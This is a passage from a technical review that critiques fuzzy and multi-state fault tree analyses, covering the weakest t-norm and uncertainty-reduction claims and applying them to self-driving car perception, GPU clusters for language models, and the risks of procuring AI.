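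However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because some of the difference between the results must come from the inputs or from the assumptions about how the errors are related. The mixed analysis gives at least a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 0.0476. The purely probabilistic analysis gives less than a 95% chance of this, since its 95% limit is 0.0603. These results can't both be right if the two analyses use the same information about the failure rates and the same assumptions.

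### Narrower results from the same information

Some researchers claim to reduce uncertainty by changing the arithmetic. Kumar (2018), in *A Novel Weakest t-norm based Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis*, replaces the minimum in the extension principle with the weakest t-norm, which combines two degrees to give 0 unless one of them is exactly 1. A set of basic probabilities therefore has a degree above 0 only if all but at most one of them are exactly at their peaks, where the degree is 1.

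For the ten events, this shrinks the range from 0.010–0.030 to 0.019–0.021. If all ten probabilities were 0.0022, each would have a membership of 0.8 in its triangle, and the top event would have a probability of 0.0218. Kumar's formula gives that value a membership of 0, so an analyst who uses it in effect assumes that at most one of the ten estimates can be wrong.

The problem is clearer in larger trees. With 100 such events, the interval runs from 0.095 to 0.26, but Kumar's range extends only 0.0008 on either side of its peak. A single event's triangle extends 0.001 on either side, so the method makes the result for 100 uncertain components look more precise than the estimate for any one of them.

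Kumar applies the method to the protection system of a type of American reactor, using six experts' ratings of 26 basic events. His range for the top event on the possibility scale is 0.454 to 0.510, about a tenth as wide as the 0.176 to 0.743 from an earlier method by Purba and colleagues. He calls his results more exact, but he compares them with the earlier method, not with reactor records. He also repeats the calculation with the lowest expert rating for each event, and then with the highest. Converted to probabilities, the results are 0.00000058 and 0.00058, a thousandfold difference. The experts still disagree by this much, but the narrow fuzzy number doesn't show it.

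Kumar defends the method because it keeps triangular fuzzy numbers triangular and controls the growth of uncertainty during the calculation. Keeping the numbers triangular is convenient, but controlling the growth is an advantage only if the growth is a mistake. A total that depends on ten unknown quantities should usually be less certain, in absolute terms, than one that depends on a single unknown quantity.

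In *A novel algorithm for model uncertainty reduction in trapezoidal fuzzy fault tree*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a 45.25% reduction in "model uncertainty". They use alpha-cuts to remove the error caused by the shortcut of multiplying only the defining values of fuzzy numbers. But removing a calculation error doesn't make the inputs any better known, and the corrected result can even be wider. In the earlier OR gate example, the exact cut at alpha 0.5 was slightly wider than the shortcut's.

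The 45.25% is an average of percentage differences between two methods, not a measure of the width of any range. Zhang and colleagues calculated the importance of eight basic events in a fault tree for an explosion, using both the shortcut and their own method, and averaged the eight differences. An event's importance is how much the top event's probability falls when the event is left out. Seven of the importance values were higher under their method and one was lower, but they counted all eight differences as reductions in uncertainty. Two of the differences are 100% because a value of 0.0001 became 0.0002. Since the values are rounded to four decimal places, the true change in those two could be anything from almost nothing to a fivefold increase. Without them, the average is 27%.

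The new method also has an error. In one test, nine events feed an OR gate, and an AND gate combines its output with a tenth event whose probability is at most 0.09. The top event's probability therefore can't exceed 0.09, but Zhang and colleagues' median for it is 0.1147. Their formula for trees with both kinds of gate adds up the probabilities of the cut sets, which counts overlaps more than once. The overlaps matter here because three of the nine events have central probabilities above 0.4 and would often occur together. The shortcut gives 0.1282 for the same event, and Zhang and colleagues record the difference between the two values as an uncertainty reduction of 10.6%.

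They also tested the method's stability by changing some input probabilities by up to 15%, and report that the output varied by less than 1%. That output was the percentage difference between the two methods, not the probability of the top event, so the test doesn't support their advice that engineers can accept poorer data for rare failures.

Neither paper's claim rests on new information about the system, because the inputs were the same before and after. To narrow the range for just one of the ten events from 0.001–0.003 to 0.0018–0.0022, engineers would need to test that component about 190,000 times, and the interval for the top event would shrink by only 8%. Using the weakest t-norm shrinks that interval by 90% with no new tests.

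### Causes missing from the tree

Every range so far applies only to the tree the analyst drew. Suppose each of the ten events has a probability of 0.002, but the system can also fail from an eleventh cause that nobody thought of, with probability 0.02. The true probability of failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.998¹⁰ = 0.039. This value is outside the interval and has membership 0 in the fuzzy result, even though the analyst was right about all ten events.

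The analyst could have covered the true figure by raising the upper limit for each event to just over 0.004, but had no reason to choose that value. The wider ranges would also mislead engineers about what to repair. According to the tree, the system would never fail if all ten components were perfect, but in fact it would still fail 2% of the time.

Fuzzy numbers can't account for events missing from the fault tree, because a membership function describes possible values for an event already in the tree. Probability distributions and intervals have the same limit. Aven and Zio call this kind of ignorance "completeness uncertainty" and say that decision makers commonly guard against it with safety margins and several layers of protection.

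Flage and colleagues suggest checking the assumptions behind the numbers one by one. In their example, a risk analysis for a process plant assumes that leaking gas ignites immediately. The analysts ask how likely a delay of 30 seconds would be and how many more people it might kill. If the answers change the result substantially and little evidence supports the assumption, they examine the assumption further. This can reveal a missing branch, but only if the branch was left out because of an assumption that somebody has noticed.

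An analyst can also add "any other cause" to the tree as an eleventh event. If its probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the top event's probability runs from 0.010 to 1, a range too wide to be useful. Records of the whole system can narrow this range because they count failures from every cause. In 2,000 uses, the system with the hidden cause would fail about 79 times, while the highest average consistent with the original tree is 59. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the engineers would have good evidence that the tree was wrong, but they would still have to find the error.

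## Applications to autonomous and machine-learning systems

Engineers could discover the eleventh cause in the last example only by counting how often the whole system failed. Models of AI systems also need to be checked against observed failures. Researchers have built such models for self-driving cars, the computers that run language models, and government purchases of AI. The useful questions about each model are what it grades, where its numbers come from, whether it represents what a learned component does or only the equipment around it, and whether anyone has done that check.

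### A failure budget for a self-driving car

Dai and Kantarci (2025) drew a fault tree for collisions with 29 basic events in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Five are sensor failures, and fourteen are failures of perception, the software that interprets the sensor data. Three are failures of decision-making, three are failures of motion control, and the other four come from outside the car, such as bad weather or a cyberattack. The perception events include typical failures of learned components, such as misclassifying an object or meeting an unusual case that training did not cover. The tree treats every event as either happening or not, so it does not represent degrees of failure.

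Dai and Kantarci took their target failure rate from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for hardware and software malfunctions. The standard sorts requirements into classes, and they chose class B, which has a limit of 100 failures per billion hours. That limit is for random hardware failures, but they applied it to the whole car, including software. They then gave the basic events random failure rates that kept the total within the limit.

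Perception receives 46.06 of the 100 failures, and the paper concludes that it contributes most to the risk of a collision. (One passage prints 40.06, but the subsystems add up to 100 only with 46.06.)

The shape of the tree explains nearly all of this result. Only 18 of the 29 events can cause a collision on their own. All five sensors have to fail together to cause one, and six of the perception events matter only in pairs. With rates this low, such combinations add almost nothing. The last column shows what each subsystem would receive if the 18 events had equal rates:

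| Subsystem | Events that suffice alone | Failures per billion hours | With equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | 8 | 46.06 | 44.4 |
| **External causes** | 4 | 18.93 | 22.2 |
| **Decision-making** | 3 | 18.85 | 16.7 |
| **Motion control** | 3 | 16.16 | 16.7 |

Perception ranks highest because the tree has more events for it. Three of those events are errors in locating the car. Merging them into one would lower perception's share under equal weighting from 44.4% to 37.5%, even though the car would be unchanged.

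Dai and Kantarci also converted the tree into a Bayesian network, in order to update each event's probability on the assumption that a collision has happened. For an event that suffices alone, Bayes' theorem reduces to a division:

P(event, given a collision) = P(event) / P(collision)

The divisor is the same for all 18 events, so the update can't change their order.

The paper's only check is internal. The original target of 100 failures per billion hours gives a probability of 0.001 over the assumed 10,000 hours, and both the tree and the network return 0.001. This confirms only that the conversion preserved the arithmetic.

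Dai and Kantarci present their rates as targets for designers, which is a reasonable use of a fault tree, since a budget doesn't have to describe existing cars. But a random draw gives a designer no reason to allot more of the budget to one component than to another. The targets are also hard to apply to a learned component. The budget allows the car to miss an existing object 6.46 times per billion hours, or once in 155 million hours. Detectors miss objects far more often than that, mostly without harm, so the target makes sense only for misses that lead to a collision. To relate misses to collisions, a designer would need something like Czarnecki and Kuwajima's calculation of how much lost braking time causes a crash.

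### Four kinds of weather

Dai's master's thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), repeats the collision study and adds a case about object detection. Dai got some of the numbers for the new case by running PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in laser scans, on KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car with lidar and cameras. The rest came from published research and expert judgement.

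The top event is "object detection failure", and the ten basic events include bad weather, occlusion (something hiding the object), rare driving scenarios and errors in the camera or lidar. After converting the tree into a Bayesian network, Dai gave two of the variables four states each. Weather can be sunny, cloudy, rainy or foggy, and an object can be fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or "unknown". In the network, both variables influence the event "failure to detect objects". Detection itself still either works or fails, so the extra states describe the situation rather than the failure, as they do in Gansch and colleagues' network.

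The thesis numbers the four states from 0 for fully visible to 3 for unknown. The first three describe how much of the object is hidden, but "unknown" means the records lack this information. An analyst who read the numbers as a ranking would treat a missing label as worse than a largely hidden object.

Dai then set the top event to "failed" and looked at how the other probabilities changed. The last column of this table gives the probability of a detection failure when the condition is present, divided by the probability when it is absent. It follows from the other two columns by Bayes' theorem.

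| Condition | Before | Given a failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occlusion** | 49.50% | 58.72% | 1.45 |
| **Adverse weather** | 37.78% | 45.76% | 1.39 |
| **Limits of the sensor fusion algorithm** | 18.02% | 23.89% | 1.43 |
| **Failure to detect objects** | 12.81% | 17.30% | 1.42 |
| **Detecting non-existent objects** | 6.07% | 7.91% | 1.33 |

The thesis concludes that weather and occlusion contribute most to detection failures. Occlusion doesn't necessarily cause 58.72% of these failures, because it is present about half the time in the model anyway. Each condition in the table makes a failure roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely. Occlusion and weather rank highest mainly because they are common, and their frequency depends on where and when people drive.

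A more serious problem is that the fault tree's gates make every basic event except the camera and lidar errors enough on its own to make detection fail. If so, weather and occlusion alone would make detection fail 1 − 0.6222 × 0.505 = 69% of the time, assuming they are independent. The published figures suggest that much of this logic carried over to the network. For any event that is enough on its own, dividing the first percentage by the second gives the overall probability of failure, and the five rows give values between 74% and 84%. A detector that failed that often would be useless, and the thesis itself puts the probability of missing an object at 12.81%.

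An OR gate models partial occlusion as always causing a miss, when it only makes one more likely. The four-state variable could correct this if the analyst entered a separate miss rate for each level. Suppose the detector misses 2% of fully visible objects, 10% of partly hidden ones and 40% of largely hidden ones, and these groups make up 50%, 35% and 15% of the objects the car encounters. The overall miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.035 + 0.06 = 10.5%, and more than half of the misses involve largely hidden objects.

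Dai acknowledges that the probabilities rest mainly on expert assumptions or hypothetical failure rates, because public data from real driving are lacking. Dai proposes gathering data next from field tests and records of cars in use. Until someone does, the results of the thesis describe the model rather than the detector's measured performance on the road.

### Eight sensors and 256 states

Häring, Mopuru and colleagues (2023), in *Overall Markov diagram design and simulation example for scalable safety analysis*, use a Markov model to study a car's sensors. The model follows the system as it moves from state to state over time, so it is not a fault tree. The car has two cameras, two radars, two lidars and two GPS receivers. Each sensor either works or has failed, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Colours mark how critical each combination is, so the sensing system as a whole has grades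 even though each sensor has only two states.

The simulated car starts with every sensor working. Sensors fail or are repaired one at a time until both sensors of some type have failed, which the model treats as a complete failure with no recovery. In 81 of the 256 combinations of working and failed sensors, at least one sensor of every type still works. Another 108 are complete failures that the car can reach, and the remaining 67 never occur because the model stops at the first complete failure.

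This rule is nearly the opposite of the one in the collision tree. With 1 for a working sensor and 0 for a failed one, the two structure functions are:

Dai and Kantarci: φ = max(camera, lidar, radar, GPS, motion sensor)

Häring and colleagues: φ = min(max(C₁, C₂), max(R₁, R₂), max(L₁, L₂), max(G₁, G₂))

In the collision tree, a car whose only working sensor is its GPS receiver does not count as having a sensing failure. In the Markov model, a car that has lost both GPS receivers has failed completely, even if every camera, radar and lidar works. If each sensor independently has a 0.01 probability of being out of order, the probability of a sensing failure is 1 in 10 billion under the collision tree's rule and about 4 in 10,000 under the Markov model's. Neither rule seems right for most roads. Both leave out degraded states, such as that of a car that has lost GPS but could probably still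 pull over safely.

Häring and colleagues took sample failure and repair rates from one of their earlier papers. They set the rates for one camera and one lidar very high, as if dirt often covered the front sensors. With these rates, the simulated car unsurprisingly tends to end up with both cameras or both lidars out of action. The model leaves out the car's surroundings and the software that interprets the images, so a clean camera counts as working even if the network processing its images fails to detect a pedestrian. The paper does not compare its results with failures of real cars.

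Häring and colleagues suggest adding a degraded state for each sensor and estimate how much computation extra states require. They consider about 10,000 system states the limit for an hour-long simulation on an ordinary laptop. Eight sensors with three states each would need 6,561 system states, so this model could have included a "dirty" state between working and failed. Four states each would need 65,536. The paper's full diagram of a self-driving car has 26 subsystems and functions, which makes 67 million combinations with two states each and 4.5 quadrillion with four.

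### Computers that run language models

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated their algorithm on a computing cluster, which brings multi-state methods closer to language models than the car studies do. The cluster's states could describe its capacity, such as how many processors work, or the quality of the answers it delivers. The paper's abstract doesn't specify which, but capacity is more likely because the parts of a cluster are machines. The algorithm's speed has no bearing on whether the language models answer well.

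Losses of computing capacity are easy to grade. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a system that keeps language models running when some of the graphics processors (GPUs) under them fail. One simulation of 64 GPUs in eight servers follows records of GPU availability in Google's cloud, with each failure switching off a random GPU and each recovery restoring one. The tests measure how much work the servers complete and how long users wait. The system isn't a fault tree, but the number of working GPUs in a server, such as seven of eight, would make a good state for one because an engineer can count them and measure the effect on speed.

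Training clusters need a different structure function. *Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting slow machines, explains that thousands of GPUs must regularly wait for one another during training, so one slow machine can hold up the rest. The job therefore follows the minimum rule of a series system, with speed as the level. If a job uses 1,000 machines and each has a 0.1% chance of running slowly, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. An ordinary tree that counted only broken machines would miss this loss. According to *Guard*, machines can also pass standard checks and slow down later under real training traffic, so their state depends on the workload.

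Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied incidents in the production systems that run large language models. An engineer with access to records of such incidents could compare them with a capacity model's predictions.

A computing cluster's capacity and the quality of the answers it produces can vary separately. At full capacity, a model running on the cluster can quickly answer a parent's question with ten times the safe dose of a medicine. If the cluster has lost half its processors, the answer may take much longer but give the right dose.

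An operator's policy could connect the two. Suppose a service switches to a smaller model whenever too few processors work, which happens 5% of the time. The large model gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of medical questions and the small one to 1%:

P(dangerous answer) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145

About a third of the dangerous answers come from the 5% of the time when the cluster is short of processors. A multi-state tree could represent this well by treating the cluster's state as a condition that affects the answers. The 5% figure would come from records of hardware failures, but somebody would still have to test both models to get their error rates.

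### Scoring the risks of buying AI

*Fuzzy Failure Modes Effect and Criticality Analysis of the Procurement Process* (Alshehhi, Cheaitou and Rashid, 2023) uses a fuzzy method to rank the risks that public bodies in the United Arab Emirates face when they buy AI systems. The method extends the failure mode and effects analysis that Schmitt and colleagues adapted for machine learning. It produces a list of scored risks and isn't a fault tree, because it has no gates and no top event.

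The list of risks came from published research and 40 interviews with practitioners, and 15 experts rated the risks on the usual three scales from 1 to 10. Alshehhi and colleagues wrote 1,000 if-then rules, as many as there are combinations of ratings, instead of multiplying the ratings to get the ordinary score. The rules turn the ratings into fuzzy classes such as "low" or "high", which the method then defuzzifies.

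The paper's example rule shows that the choice of risk class involves judgement. The ratings are 10 for occurrence, 6 for severity and 6 for detection, which multiply to 360, but the rule puts the risk in the class "high". On the paper's scale, "low" peaks at 300, the next class up at 400, and "high" at 900. The rule's wording also describes detection as impossible, which should rate 10, but even then the product would be 600, the peak of "medium".

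The higher class may be the right one, since a problem that is certain to occur and hard to notice could deserve more attention than the product of its ratings suggests. But whoever wrote the rule chose that class; it didn't come from the fuzzy arithmetic. The final ranking depends on a thousand such decisions.

The highest priorities include privacy and security, integration with existing systems, malfunction and ethical risks. Alshehhi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy scores rank the risks realistically, based on a comparison with ordinary scores, but both sets of scores start from the same experts' opinions. Comparing the ranking with records of AI projects that ran late, broke down or leaked data would be a better test.

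The study also covers learned behaviour in little detail. "Malfunction" is a single item on the list, so a language model's wrong doses, invented facts and dangerous instructions would all have to share one set of ratings.

### Comparison with observed failures

| Study | Method | What it grades | Source of the numbers | Learned behaviour | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Kantarci | fault tree and Bayesian network | nothing | random rates within a target | named as events that happen or don't | network reproduces the tree's result |
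| Dai, detection case | fault tree and Bayesian network | weather and occlusion | a detector's test results, literature, experts | partly measured, but still two-valued | none against failures in use |
| Häring and colleagues | Markov model | the sensing system as a whole | sample rates | left out | none against failures in use |
| Jiang and colleagues | multi-state Bayesian networks | a cluster and a driving system, probably by capacity | not given in the abstract | not mentioned in the abstract | computing speed |
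| Alshehhi and colleagues | fuzzy scoring of risks | risks of buying AI | fifteen experts | one item on a list | ordinary scores from the same experts |

None of these studies is known to test a multi-state or fuzzy tree of learned behaviour against failures recorded in the field. The related work in earlier sections doesn't provide such a test either, because Zeller's deficiency trees have no probabilities to test and HIP-LLM, though it uses real test results, isn't a fault tree.

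However, the sample is small and mostly covers cars and computing clusters. It includes no fuzzy fault trees of autonomous ships, drones or road vehicles, and no fault trees for language-model agents, so somebody may have made the comparison in those areas. Dai mentions one study that combined a fault tree with a Bayesian network to assess the danger drones pose to the public.

The difficulty of such a test depends greatly on what the model predicts. To support the limit of 100 collisions per billion hours at the 95% level, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a collision. That would take 10,000 cars about a year at eight hours a day, and if the software were updated during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count. The 12.81% chance of missing an object is far easier to check. About 480 objects, chosen independently from the roads where the car will drive,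 would be enough to measure it to within three percentage points. Testing whether the rate rises with occlusion as the model predicts would take a similar number at each level of occlusion.
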